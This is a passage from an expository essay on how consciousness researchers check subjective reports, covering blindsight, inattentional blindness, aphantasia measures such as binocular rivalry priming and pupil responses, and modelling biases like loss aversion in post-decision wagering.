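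Phillips accepts this explanation, since it allows a single conscious signal to guide GY in both tasks. He thinks GY's criterion is unstable partly because GY cannot draw on earlier experiences to steady it. Michel and Lau accept that the criterion may drift, but suggest this is because GY has no conscious experience of stationary targets to set it by. Moving targets would not cause the same trouble, because GY is sometimes aware of them. So both sides can agree that the criterion drifted and still disagree about whether GY saw anything.

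Michel and Lau also question whether a conservative criterion always reflects how people answer. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but nobody has a faint experience of an elephant each time. Michel and Lau suggest that a sensory signal may have to pass a perceptual criterion before it produces any experience, and a separate response criterion before the person says "seen". Fines and rewards can shift the response criterion without changing what the person experiences. Signal detection theory does not distinguish the two criteria, so the same hit and false-alarm rates could come from a strict criterion of either kind. The value of c therefore measures how seldom GY says "seen" relative to the signal, but not whether he has experiences that he doesn't report.

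Michel and Lau agree with Phillips that some patients are aware of some targets, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. Phillips agrees with them that vision on the blind side differs in kind from ordinary vision. They disagree about whether patients are conscious of the features that they discriminate. This matters because a vague feeling that something happened would not explain how the patient GY can tell which way a line is tilted.

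The patients' own descriptions do not resolve this. *Visual experience and blindsight*, a methodological review, finds that the many remarks in the literature about patients' remaining visual experience often contradict each other. Patients' answers can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. GY answered "no" across most of his blind side when Stoerig and Barth asked whether he saw a bright spot, but "yes" almost everywhere when they asked whether he was aware of it. Phillips counts this as evidence of conscious vision. Michel and Lau suggest that GY may instead have learned to notice side effects of the target, such as his own eye movements, which would let him know that something was there without consciously seeing what it was.

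### Objects that people deny noticing

Blindsight is rare, and much of the dispute concerns one man. The same question arises when people with healthy vision fail to notice something in plain view. In the best-known example, viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many have concluded that people are completely unaware of the object they miss. They usually base this on people answering "no" when asked whether they noticed anything unusual.

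*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five online experiments that tested that conclusion with more than 25,000 people. In the first, a cross appeared for 200 milliseconds and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared with the cross, near the left or right edge of the display. After judging the cross again, people said whether they had noticed anything unusual. The experimenters then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on.

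Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6% of those 107 chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each person could contribute only one such trial, because afterwards a line would no longer be unexpected. Nartker and colleagues therefore pooled everyone's answers and calculated d′ as if they came from one observer. This group d′ was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.85).

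In three of the experiments, some people were shown no unexpected object but answered the same questions. Their answers gave a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate c for the question about noticing. In the fifth experiment, for example, about 71% of people shown an object said they had noticed something, compared with about 7% of people shown nothing, so c was 0.45.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | Denied noticing it | Group d′ of those who denied noticing it | c |
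|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 29% | Location 0.51 | No blank trials |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 28% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 31% | Location 0.34 (only people highly confident that they had noticed nothing) | No blank trials |
| 4 | Black or white moving shape, 5 seconds | 57% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, location 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Orange or green moving shape, 5 seconds | 29% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, location 0.03 | 0.45 |

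Every d′ in the table is significantly above zero except those for location in the last two experiments. Nartker and colleagues suspect that the colour result in the fourth experiment is too high. People counting bounces of black squares were much more likely to notice a black shape than a white one, so someone who had noticed nothing could work out that the shape was probably white. The fifth experiment used colours that did not match the squares, and the d′ for colour fell to 0.12.

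Some of these effects are small. An observer with no preference for either answer would be right about 52% of the time with a d′ of 0.12, and about 55% with a d′ of 0.23. Detecting such a small advantage over chance takes thousands of people, whereas GY judged motion almost perfectly.

A group result also doesn't show how the information is spread among individuals. The 63.6% in the first experiment could come from everyone having a weak impression of the line, or from about 27% knowing exactly where it was while the other 73% saw nothing and guessed, since 27% plus half of 73% is about 63.5%. In the third experiment, the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance, which makes it less likely that the result came only from people who were unsure of their "no". But a minority of those 204 might have produced the group's above-chance score.

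The experiments show that a person who answers "no" may still have taken something in, but not that she was conscious of it. Nartker and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answers could reflect unconscious processing, as most researchers believe they do in blindsight. They favour conscious vision because they think deliberate judgements about a stimulus are evidence of consciousness unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise, but they call this interpretation tentative and secondary to their main finding. The dispute over blindsight is about whether deliberate judgements are such evidence.

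The journal *eLife*'s assessment of the first version of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, by Nartker and colleagues, reported the conclusion that people retain some awareness of the objects they miss. Its assessment of the final version refers instead to sensitivity to the objects' features. One reviewer said that the results supported "a modest but important conclusion" about using sub-optimal methods to collect reports after the event. Participants are asked whether they noticed anything unusual only after the trial, so someone who saw a line may still answer "no" because she has forgotten it or did not think it was unusual.

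In a separate article, *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel describes a mistake that could affect the interpretation of such experiments. The mistake, which he calls the criterion content fallacy, is to treat evidence that someone was conscious of *something* as evidence that she was conscious of the feature she had to judge. His main example is an experiment by Megan Peters and Lau, in which people judged the tilt of a striped pattern in two intervals and then bet on one of their judgements. Sometimes one of the intervals contained no pattern. As soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they bet more often on the interval with the pattern, which seemed to show that they had perceived the tilt consciously. Michel objects that someone who consciously saw only a greyish blob would have placed the same bets, even if she had perceived the tilt unconsciously.

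The same could be true of a person who missed the red or blue line. If she admitted, when pressed, that something had flickered at the edge of the screen, that would not show that she had consciously seen its colour. To find out whether she had, a researcher has to ask her both which colour it was and how that colour looked to her.

### Experience that varies or has no definite value

Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because two of them gave different readings in the same bath. Researchers rarely have comparable evidence about experience. GY's 43% and 3% come from different trials, so they would be inconsistent only if his experience had been the same on both sides, which is the point in dispute. His answers about being "aware" and about "seeing" would be inconsistent only if the two words meant the same to him. Someone in an inattentional blindness experiment gives only one answer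 about the unexpected object, so researchers have nothing to compare it with.

Repeating a trial doesn't remove the difficulty. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy points out that an experience may change from one moment to the next when no steady stimulus keeps it stable, as in mental imagery. Even with a steady stimulus, nobody knows how much experience varies between trials.

Irvine's doubt about whether an experience always has one definite value applies here too. Nartker and colleagues recommend treating awareness as a matter of degree. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether a very faint experience counts as consciousness of the line. Two observers could then have the same faint experience and give opposite answers without either being wrong. Researchers could still compare degrees of awareness, but they would need a scale that means the same thing to different people.

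### The primacy objection

According to the primacy objection, researchers must not favour d′ over someone's report, even if they had a good reason to, because each of us learned from introspection that we can usually identify what we consciously see.

Mckilliam attributes the idea to Goldman, among others, and finds a clear statement of it in a 2021 article by Overgaard and Sandberg. They argue that we could only know that an objective measure concerns the experience under study through an earlier correlation with introspection, so the measure "cannot have any higher precision than the introspective observation/report". Mckilliam thinks this worry is reasonable, and notes that Michel himself invites readers to consider their own case when he links d′ with consciousness.

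The claim about precision is too strong if the errors are random. Suppose each of Ana's ratings misses the true clarity of her experience by about 10 points on a scale of 100, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The average of 100 ratings would typically miss by only about 1 point. If researchers calibrated a very steady brain measure using only such averages, it could still be more accurate about a single trial than Ana's rating of that trial.

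Averaging does not correct a steady bias. If Ana always rated her experience 10 points too low, the average would also be 10 points too low, and so would the brain measure. The primacy objection is therefore much stronger against attempts to correct an error that everyone's reports share than against attempts to correct an occasional lapse.

### A thermometer that overrules the hand

To answer the objection, Mckilliam needs a case in which we trust a measure over a sensation that nothing else contradicts. The history of the thermometer seems to offer a simple answer, but the example of two hands in lukewarm water is not such a case. The hands feel different temperatures in the same water, so we already have reason to doubt the sensations without a thermometer.

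He therefore changes the example. You put a hand in one bucket and the water feels cold. You then put it in a second bucket and the water feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both. Two buckets can have different temperatures, so your sensations do not contradict each other and the Principle of Single Value does not help.

Mckilliam considers three explanations for a disagreement between a thermometer and what your hand feels. The two might be unrelated, but then their usual agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence. The thermometer might have gone wrong this time, or the sensation might be mistaken. If nobody can find anything that would have disturbed a normally reliable thermometer, he concludes that the best explanation is an error of sensation. We can use a thermometer to correct sensation without contradiction, even though we first trusted thermometers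 because their readings agreed with sensation.

As it stands, the argument treats the thermometer and your hand unequally. Your hand is normally reliable too, so one could equally ask what disturbed it. The example is convincing partly because we know of a likely cause. The first bucket may have cooled your hand, making the second feel warmer. We could check by trying the buckets in the opposite order. If whichever bucket came second felt warmer, the order would explain the sensation, and we would have a reason to distrust the hand without relying on the thermometer.

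Mckilliam calls this way of thinking natural kind reasoning, a method that the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne had already applied to consciousness. It repeatedly uses inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. Researchers first treat introspective reports as a fallible guide to consciousness, then look for abilities and brain processes that go with those reports so regularly that a shared underlying mechanism is the best explanation. When a report later conflicts with the other measures, they use evidence about that mechanism to decide which to believe.

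Michael Pauen and John-Dylan Haynes had also appealed to the best explanation in 2021. Mckilliam mentions them among several writers who would settle conflicts between reports and other evidence in this way, but he thinks these discussions did not fully answer the sceptics. He adds that researchers use this kind of inference more than once, first to establish that two measures have a common cause, and then to find out what went wrong when the measures diverge.

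### Does the best explanation settle blindsight?

Both sides in the blindsight dispute claim to have the simpler explanation. In 1983, Campion, Latto and Smith argued that degraded vision and different response criteria are a more parsimonious explanation than vision without awareness, and Phillips builds on their case. Their explanation avoids assuming a second, unconscious kind of visual discrimination. Michel and Lau argue that it is simpler not to assume experiences that the patients never acknowledge. Which assumption is more important to avoid depends on how common one already thinks unconscious perception is.

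Suppose two theorists agree that a conscious patient would almost certainly discriminate the target, and that an unconscious one would almost certainly deny seeing it. Before seeing the patient's results, they also agree that she is as likely as not to be conscious of the target. They disagree about how often conscious patients deny seeing it and how often unconscious patients can discriminate it.

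| Invented example | Conscious patients who deny seeing | Unconscious patients who can discriminate | Probability that this patient is conscious of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist sympathetic to Phillips | 40% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Theorist sympathetic to Michel and Lau | 10% | 40% | 0.20 |

Both theorists reason correctly from the same results. To find out whose rates are right, they would have to examine patients whose consciousness is not in dispute, and there are few of those. They could estimate the rates in people with healthy vision, but damage to the visual cortex may change both rates.

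Mckilliam's method is supposed to avoid this deadlock by finding the mechanism behind conscious vision. But in ordinary vision, discrimination, reports of seeing and many kinds of brain activity occur together, so ordinary cases do not show which of them matters. Blindsight separates them, which is why theorists want to use it as evidence. Phillips quotes the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who cites blindsight in support of the theory that visual awareness depends on feedback to the primary visual cortex. Someone who accepted the theory for that reason would already have assumed that GY is right to deny seeing, so they could not then use his missing feedback to show that he is right.

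This supports Irvine's suspicion that researchers choose between reports and behaviour according to the theory they prefer. Mckilliam himself says that the two choices are probably closely linked, which makes consensus difficult. He replies that explanations can be tested further. For instance, a theorist could look for evidence about feedback that doesn't depend on blindsight. If that evidence supported the theory, GY's missing feedback would become a real reason to believe him.

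The bets have ruled out general caution as an explanation of GY's reports. Training may be more informative. If patients learned to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and began to describe the features they were judging, the case for faint experience would be stronger. If they never did, despite good discrimination and plenty of practice, Phillips would have to explain why people can learn to use other strange experiences but not these. Neither outcome would be conclusive, since training might create experiences the patients did not have before.

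So inference to the best explanation can justify trusting one procedure over another when researchers can test the rival explanations separately. In blindsight they can only partly do this, because the two main explanations make many of the same predictions. Mckilliam demonstrates his method in detail on mental imagery, where researchers can compare people's reports with several bodily responses at once.

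## Checking reports of mental imagery against bodily and behavioural measures

When people picture their own house from the street, most say the experience is a little like faintly seeing it. Others say they have no such experience and simply know what the house looks like. Psychologists call the reported absence of visual imagery aphantasia, and about 4% of people have it, according to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025). Francis Galton described such differences in 1880. Mckilliam notes that psychologists' failure to resolve disagreements about imagery contributed to the collapse of introspectionist psychology about a century ago.

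People's reports of mental imagery might differ because their experiences differ, because they describe similar experiences differently, or because some of them are wrong about what they experience. Researchers cannot use d′ to tell which explanation is right, since an imagined house is not a stimulus that someone can detect or miss. They have found several other reference procedures in the past decade.

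### The imagery questionnaire

Most researchers measure imagery with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. Each of its 16 items asks people to imagine part of a familiar scene and rate the image from 1 ("No image at all") to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). One pass through the items gives a total between 16 and 80. Marks had people go through them twice, first with their eyes open and then with them closed, for a total between 32 and 160. His original scale also ran in the opposite direction, with low numbers for vivid imagery, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which version she used. The scores below are for one pass, and higher scores mean more vivid imagery.

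According to Mckilliam, self-described aphantasics typically score below 20, so they give the lowest answer to nearly every item. But researchers usually use a higher cutoff. Monzel, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Why indecisive trials matter*, count anyone who scores 32 or less as aphantasic. Someone could score 32 by reporting a weak image on every item (an answer of 2), so a group of "aphantasics" may include people who report some imagery.

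### Binocular rivalry

When a researcher shows red horizontal lines to one eye and green vertical lines to the other, people usually see one pattern at a time rather than a blend. This is called binocular rivalry. Imagining one of the patterns beforehand makes people more likely to see it first, an effect called priming.

Keogh and Pearson (2018), in *The blind mind*, used priming to investigate whether aphantasics lack images or have images that they fail to notice. They tested fifteen people who identified themselves as aphantasic. On each trial, a letter indicated which of two patterns to imagine for six seconds. Participants rated the vividness of their image and then looked at both patterns. Unlike people in general, the aphantasics showed almost no priming. The philosopher Bence Nanay, in *Unconscious mental imagery* (2020), points out that a bright background during the six seconds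 weakened priming in the comparison group but made no difference to the aphantasics. Since the aphantasics had hardly any priming to weaken, this adds little to the main result.

Keogh and Pearson, in *Revisiting the blind mind* (2024), found the same lack of priming in more than fifty aphantasics. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (2024) describes a separate experiment with 30 people. Ordinary imagers saw the pattern they had imagined on 61.3% of trials and aphantasics on 52.6%, where chance is 50%.

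In these experiments people say which pattern they saw, and someone who has just imagined red may be more inclined to answer "red" when she is unsure. Experimenters add mock trials with an unambiguous picture to catch people who just name what they imagined. But as Monzel and colleagues acknowledge, people might answer mock trials correctly and still favour the imagined colour in their answers when the picture is ambiguous.

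Welker, Pető-Plaszkó and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodiversity in mental simulation*, avoided the problem by tracking people's eye movements instead of asking for answers. They showed each eye a pattern moving in a different direction, and people's eyes follow whichever pattern they currently see. Beforehand, people either pictured one of the patterns or thought about its direction without picturing it.

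| VVIQ score | People | Eyes followed the primed direction after picturing it | After only thinking about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 48 | 22 | 49.2% | 56.8% |
| 48 to 74 | 53 | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| 75 or more | 14 | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Picturing the pattern had more effect on people with higher scores and none on the lowest-scoring group, so a bias in people's answers cannot explain the whole difference. However, just thinking about the direction had a small effect on the lowest group, so priming can occur without imagery, at least in this version of the task. Most people in that group had weak imagery rather than none, because few participants scored in the aphantasic range.

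### Frightening stories and imagined brightness

Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress. As Mckilliam recounts, aphantasics responded considerably less than other people when they read frightening stories, but about as much when they looked at frightening pictures. Their response to the pictures shows that they are not just harder to scare. A plausible explanation is that imagery amplifies the emotion in a story, and aphantasics lack this amplification. Thoughts can also affect fear without imagery, though. *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2025) concludes that people can unlearn a fear by thinking about what they fear without picturing it.

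*The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and colleagues, 2022) compared 42 students with 18 aphantasics. Each person looked at bright or dark triangles for five seconds, waited eight seconds for any after-image to fade, and then imagined the triangles. The students' pupils were wider when they imagined dark triangles than when they imagined bright ones. The aphantasics' pupils showed no significant difference, even though they responded normally to the real triangles.

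Aphantasics' pupils were wider when they had to imagine four triangles rather than one, which suggests that they were trying, since pupils widen with mental effort. It is also hard to control one's pupils deliberately. The evidence that aphantasics' pupils don't respond to imagined brightness is modest, because their data were only about three times as likely if they had no such response as if they had one.

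Kay and colleagues accepted people as aphantasic only if they scored below 32 on the VVIQ and showed less than 65% priming. Requiring both could have guaranteed that the two measures agreed in the sample, but every aphantasic volunteer met both conditions. The priming condition was also lenient, since ordinary imagers in the 2024 experiment averaged 61.3%. Among the students, those with more priming also had larger pupil responses, with a correlation of 0.62 when they imagined a single triangle. Priming and pupil response therefore seem to share something besides separating aphantasics from others.

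### Mental rotation

If aphantasics have no images, they should struggle with tasks that require them. In the mental rotation task, people decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. They take longer when the difference in angle is larger, as if they were turning an image in their heads. Zoë Pounder and colleagues found in 2022 that people who scored below 32 on the VVIQ showed the same pattern. One could conclude that these people have images without knowing it.

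Mckilliam advises caution because it is unclear whether the result holds for people who score below 20, and because aphantasics often say they solve such tasks without images. Some other evidence supports what they say. Ordinary imagers remember horizontal and vertical lines better than slanted ones, but Keogh and colleagues did not find this difference in aphantasics. Monzel and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which aphantasics rotated objects more slowly but more accurately than other people. The experimenters linked this to different strategies.

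Alternatively, rotation may use a different kind of imagery. *The blind mind* reports that aphantasics rated their spatial imagery (imagery of layout and position) above average. In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips criticizes the VVIQ for assuming that everyone's imagery lies on a single scale of vividness, and distinguishes spatial imagery from imagery of how objects look. Someone might then rotate a shape without any image of its colour or surface.

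This explanation would be suspect if researchers used it only to dismiss unexpected results, but Monzel and colleagues note evidence that the two kinds of imagery also dissociate in ordinary imagers. That is a reason to think mental rotation was always a poor reference for the VVIQ.

### Trust in groups, moments and individuals

The evidence supports some uses of imagery reports much better than others. People who deny having imagery show less priming, react less to frightening stories and have unresponsive pupils, which is hard to explain if they differ from everyone else only in how they fill in questionnaires. If, like Ben, they had ordinary experiences and a strict response criterion, their bodies should respond normally. Researchers therefore have good reason to believe that aphantasics as a group differ from other people in their imagery, although much of this evidence comes from small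 samples and a single laboratory. Like agreement between reports and d′, the results could still reflect a difference in processing that usually accompanies conscious imagery but is distinct from it.

Reports also seem to track moment-to-moment changes in a person's imagery. The students' pupils responded more on trials where they rated their image as more vivid. Vanbuckhave, Eikner and colleagues (2026), in *Pupil Size Reflects Trial‐Level Variability in Imagery Vividness During Immersive Storytelling*, found a similar pattern in three experiments with 115 people, who read or listened to stories set in bright and dark places. The more vividly people said they had imagined a story, the better their pupils matched its brightness.

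But neither group of researchers found that people with higher VVIQ scores had larger pupil responses. Kay and colleagues suggest that people can compare their own images but have trouble placing them on an absolute scale. Suppose Ana calls an image "moderately vivid" that Ben would call "vague". Each could rank their own images correctly, yet their scores would not show whose imagery was more vivid. People may even mean different things by visualizing. *Vividness of mental imagery* (2026) criticizes experiments that assume everyone sees their images in front of them, since some people may visualize without being able to place the image in the space around them.

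Researchers disagree about whether priming does better. Bouyer and colleagues found in 2025 that it did not predict how vivid people said their imagery was. Monzel and colleagues replied that this sample left out aphantasics, and that the combined correlation across the published studies was 0.29. That correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in people's vividness scores. In Monzel and colleagues' own data, from 38 aphantasics and 73 other people, priming distinguished the two groups but did not significantly predict scores within either.

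They also proposed a better way to calculate priming. People sometimes see a mixture of the two patterns, and researchers used to throw these trials away. Monzel and colleagues count each one as half a match:

priming = (matching trials + ½ × mixed trials) / all trials

In an invented example, someone sees the imagined pattern on 12 trials, the other pattern on 8 and a mixture on 12. The old method gives 12/20, or 60%, and the new one gives 18/32, or 56%. The new score accounted for 9.3% of the variation in VVIQ scores, compared with 5.6% for the old one.

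The change is sensible because a mixture favours neither pattern. But Monzel and colleagues judged its success by how well it predicted the VVIQ, which is one of the measures researchers want to check. If they kept choosing whichever formula best fitted the questionnaire, the measures would agree more closely, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the questionnaire is accurate.

Monzel and colleagues say that the correlation is too small to classify an individual. The pupil results have the same limitation. Eleven of the 18 aphantasics, but also 4 of the 42 students, had no pupil response in the expected direction when they imagined one triangle. If those rates held in a random sample of 1,000 people, about 40 of whom would be aphantasic, about 24 aphantasics and 91 other people would show no such response. Only about one in five of the people without the response would be aphantasic.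 There is therefore not yet much reason to trust a person's VVIQ score as a measure of how vivid her imagery is, and these tests are not accurate enough to correct it.

### Someone who wrongly reports imagery

Mckilliam thinks that a battery of such tests could still reveal errors in individual people's reports. He imagines that he reports imagery but shows no priming, no extra fear when he reads frightening stories and no pupil response to imagined brightness. If these effects had nothing to do with conscious imagery, it would be hard to explain why they accompany reports of imagery in other people. The experiments might have gone wrong, but if nobody can find a fault in them, the best explanation may be that he is mistaken about his own experience.

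This is natural kind reasoning applied to one person, and its strength depends on how often people with real imagery fail the tests. *Between-subject variability in the influence of mental imagery on conscious perception* describes a rivalry experiment in which many participants were more likely to see what they had imagined (priming), almost as many were less likely to see it, and another large group showed no effect. A missing priming effect is therefore weak evidence against a person's report of imagery.

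Failing three tests is stronger evidence that a report of imagery is mistaken than failing one, provided that the failures are not linked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 people who report imagery have none and fail every test, and that 20% of the 990 who do have imagery fail each test. If their failures are independent, about 8 of the 990 will fail all three, so someone who fails all three has a 56% chance of being mistaken. If their failures tend to occur together, and 5% of the 990 fail all three, the chance is 17%. The correlation between priming and pupil responses suggests that these failures tend to occur together, perhaps because people with weak imagery do poorly on both.

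Someone who failed every test might also have faint imagery and overrate it, or use "vivid" for images that others would call dim. Mckilliam classes the second error as one of communication, not introspection. Researchers would have to ask someone more carefully what she meant before concluding that she is wrong about her experience.

### Someone who wrongly denies imagery

The opposite case, where someone says she has no imagery but responds to all three tests as ordinary imagers do, is harder. She might have conscious images and be wrong about it. She might also be right, if her responses come from unconscious imagery, which her visual system forms without her experiencing it. Both explanations predict the same test results, so repeating the tests cannot decide between them.

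There is some experimental evidence for unconscious imagery. Kwok and colleagues found in 2019 that people who read the words "red apple" were more likely to see red in binocular rivalry even when they had tried *not* to imagine the apple. Nanay takes this as strong evidence that unconscious imagery causes priming. But the participants may have consciously imagined the apple anyway, or thinking about red may have been enough to cause the priming, as thinking about a direction was in Welker and colleagues' experiment.

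UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) announced that aphantasics still activate their visual cortex when they try to imagine something. That year, Michel, Lau and two colleagues described aphantasia as "imagery blindsight", while Scholz, Monzel and Liu argued that the activity does not support unconscious imagery because it doesn't share a pattern with actual seeing. Activity in the visual cortex doesn't by itself amount to an image, conscious or unconscious.

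Mckilliam proposes a further test. If the woman has only unconscious imagery, she differs from both aphantasics, who don't respond to the tests, and ordinary imagers, who experience their images. There should then be a third group of people like her, with distinctive features in their thinking or their brains. If a thorough search finds no such group, the best explanation is that she is wrong about her experience. If the group exists and she has its features, researchers have reason to believe her. If the group exists but she resembles people with conscious imagery instead, they should conclude that she is mistaken.

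The distinctive features would be hard to interpret. Suppose researchers find fifty people who deny having imagery but respond to the tests, and whose visual cortex has unusually weak connections to the front of the brain. The weak connections might stop images from becoming conscious, or they might stop people from noticing conscious images. Researchers could look for other evidence that favours one explanation over the other. For example, if the fifty also gave poor reports of faint shapes on a screen, that would give some reason to doubt their introspection, although the weak connections might also affect their conscious vision.

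Mckilliam says there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether the third group exists. Seven of the 18 aphantasics tested by Kay and colleagues had a pupil difference in the expected direction, but that alone does not make them candidates for the group. If none of the 18 had any real response, random variation would still put about nine of them in that direction.

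## Modelling the errors in reports

The tests of mental imagery all compared people's reports with some other measure. Model-calibration lets researchers check a procedure for detecting consciousness without using a second one. They model how the procedure works and predict the outcomes it should give if it is accurate. If they suspect that some factor disturbs it, they add the factor to the model and make a second set of predictions. If the actual outcomes fit the second set better, the factor is probably distorting the procedure, and researchers can correct for it or redesign the procedure to reduce the factor's influence.

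Michel takes his example from the philosopher Eran Tal's work on caesium fountain clocks, which keep time by the frequency of radiation that caesium atoms respond to. Magnetic fields and collisions between the atoms change this frequency. Physicists modelled what a clock would indicate without these disturbances, and worked out the size of the effects by comparing its indications under different conditions.

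Suppose a clock runs two units faster with a dense cloud of atoms than with a cloud half as dense. If the effect of collisions is proportional to density, collisions must add four units with the dense cloud, and physicists can subtract them. This requires a reference steady enough to compare the two runs and a theory of how the effect of collisions depends on density, but not another clock that already keeps perfect time.

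Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could do the same for introspection, which he calls "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". When Ben answers "not seen", his answer may depend on his memory, his associations and what he expects of himself, as well as on what he experienced. Irvine argued in 2019 that there may be many such factors, which probably interact in complicated ways and are likely to vary between tasks and people. We would need to know how these factors work to predict what Ben would have said without them.

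### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Michel replies that researchers only have to model systematic errors, which stay constant or change predictably when someone repeats a detection. Random errors, such as a volunteer sometimes pressing the wrong button, change unpredictably, and he thinks they largely cancel out over many trials.

Averaging over many trials does not remove every error in reports. Suppose a volunteer clearly sees a shape on 900 of 1,000 trials and names it correctly every time. On the other 100 she sees nothing and guesses between two shapes, so she is right on 50. She also presses the wrong button on 4% of trials when reporting whether she saw the shape or guessed. Her "guessed" answers then include 36 trials on which she saw the shape and 96 on which she really guessed. She is right on 84 of these 132 trials, or about 64%, and the guessing criterion would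 count this as a sign of unconscious perception. More trials would make the 64% more precise but would not move it towards 50%.

In the example, random slips barely change how often she reports seeing the shape, which falls from 90% to about 87%. They distort results much more when researchers single out the rare trials that got an unusual rating. Michel's *Confidence in consciousness research* gives a similar warning, credited to Schmidt, that if people report seeing a stimulus on 95% of trials, the few remaining trials are a poor place to look for unconscious perception.

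Some errors are systematic for one person but vary from person to person. Michel compares this to measuring a table with many rulers, each wrong in its own way, and averaging the results. If some volunteers are too strict and others too lenient, their biases should also tend to cancel out.

They may not cancel out exactly. A third observer, Cara, might be as lenient as Ben is strict, with the same d′ of 2. She would say "seen" to about 98% of the shapes and Ben to 50%, for an average of 74%. Ana's criterion is exactly halfway between theirs, but she says it to 84%, because the percentage doesn't change evenly as the criterion moves along the bell curve.

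Averaging fails completely if nearly everyone errs in the same direction, and Michel acknowledges that this probably happens with faint stimuli. People in detection tasks often try to keep their false-alarm rate at a fixed low level, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson objective. The table shows the consequences for a hypothetical observer who keeps hers at 16%. Strictness is measured by c, which is 0 for a neutral observer and higher for a stricter one.

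| d′ | Shapes she reports seeing | c | Shapes a neutral observer would report seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 0 | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.75 | 60% |

She becomes more conservative as the shapes get harder to see, even though she demands the same amount of evidence throughout. If everyone in the experiment does this, a larger group will give the same wrong answer with more confidence. Michel, in *The Old and New Criterion Problems*, adds a further cause. Experimenters usually mix strong and faint stimuli, and people tend to use a single criterion for all of them, or several that drift towards each other. A criterion that suits stimuli of medium strength is too strict for faint ones. Consciousness researchers care most about the faint stimuli, so they need a model of the bias.

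### How loss aversion affects bets

Michel's main example of such a model concerns post-decision wagering, in which people bet on their answers. Bets have some advantages over ratings. They give people a reason to answer carefully, and risking five pounds has a clearer meaning than being "fairly confident". Researchers can also adapt the method for animals. In one experiment Michel describes, rats judged the tilt of a pattern and then either waited for a sugar pellet, which came only if they were right, or moved on to the next trial.

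Bets may also be misleading, because many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it. Fleming and Dolan tested this in 2010 by briefly showing volunteers a string of letters, followed by a mask. The volunteers decided whether the letters formed a word. They then bet either £5 or 50 pence on their decision, and won or lost that amount.

Loss aversion can make a volunteer bet low even when she thinks she is probably right. If her chance of being right is p, a £5 bet brings in an average of 5p − 5(1 − p) pounds, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5 and ten times what a 50-pence bet brings in. Someone who weighed gains and losses equally should therefore bet £5 on the slightest hunch, and a low bet would mean that she thought she was guessing. If a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good, the calculation becomes 5p − 10(1 − p), and the high bet is attractive only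 when p is above about 0.67. A volunteer who thought she had a 60% chance of being right would then bet low, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that she had no idea whether she had seen a word.

Fleming and Dolan modelled an ideal observer, who gave gains and losses equal weight, and a loss-averse observer, who gave losses more weight. They could simulate how each would bet at any level of performance on the word task. The loss-averse observer made fewer high bets whether or not her answers were right, and became more reluctant to bet high as the stakes rose. (The stakes make no difference in the arithmetic above, because it includes only the relative weight of a loss.) Fleming and Dolan then varied the stakes for real volunteers. According to Michel, the volunteers' bets closely followed the predictions for the loss-averse observer, and the model also yielded an estimate of how loss-averse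 each person was.

This is good evidence that caution about money distorts bets, although it may not identify the cause. Michel mentions research that casts doubt on how strong and general loss aversion is. People may instead treat the low bet as the default and be reluctant to depart from it. That would also make high bets rarer, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would become rarer still when the stakes rise.

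In response to this finding, Dienes, Seth, Mealor and others developed "no-loss" versions of the task, in which people cannot lose money. For example, a volunteer might choose whether to win a prize if her answer is right or if a coin lands heads. However much she hates losing, she should choose her answer whenever she thinks it has a better than even chance of being right.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on an earlier result. In the experiment by Sandberg and colleagues, people who placed the lowest bet were right 42.0% of the time, which looked like a sign of unconscious perception. But if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one wins, a bet makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who knew she had a 42% chance of being right should therefore have placed the lowest bet, whether or not she was loss-averse.

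### Measures and tasks designed to reduce bias

Other researchers have built the ideal observer into the measure itself. For any d′, they can calculate how well an ideal observer's confidence ratings would separate right answers from wrong ones. They then work backwards from a volunteer's ratings to find meta-d′, the d′ at which an ideal observer's ratings would separate them as well as the volunteer's did. Meta-d′ divided by d′ is called the M-ratio. If Ana has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, her M-ratio is 0.7, so she used only part of the information behind her answers when she rated them.

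A volunteer who rates nearly everything low because she is modest can still get a high M-ratio if her few high ratings go to the right answers. Michel notes that Shekhar and Rahnev, and Xue and colleagues, have challenged the claim that such measures are fully independent of how strictly people rate. Many experimenters adjust the strength of the stimulus after each trial to keep performance steady, and Michel reports a finding by Rahnev and Fleming that this can make people's ratings look more discerning than they are.

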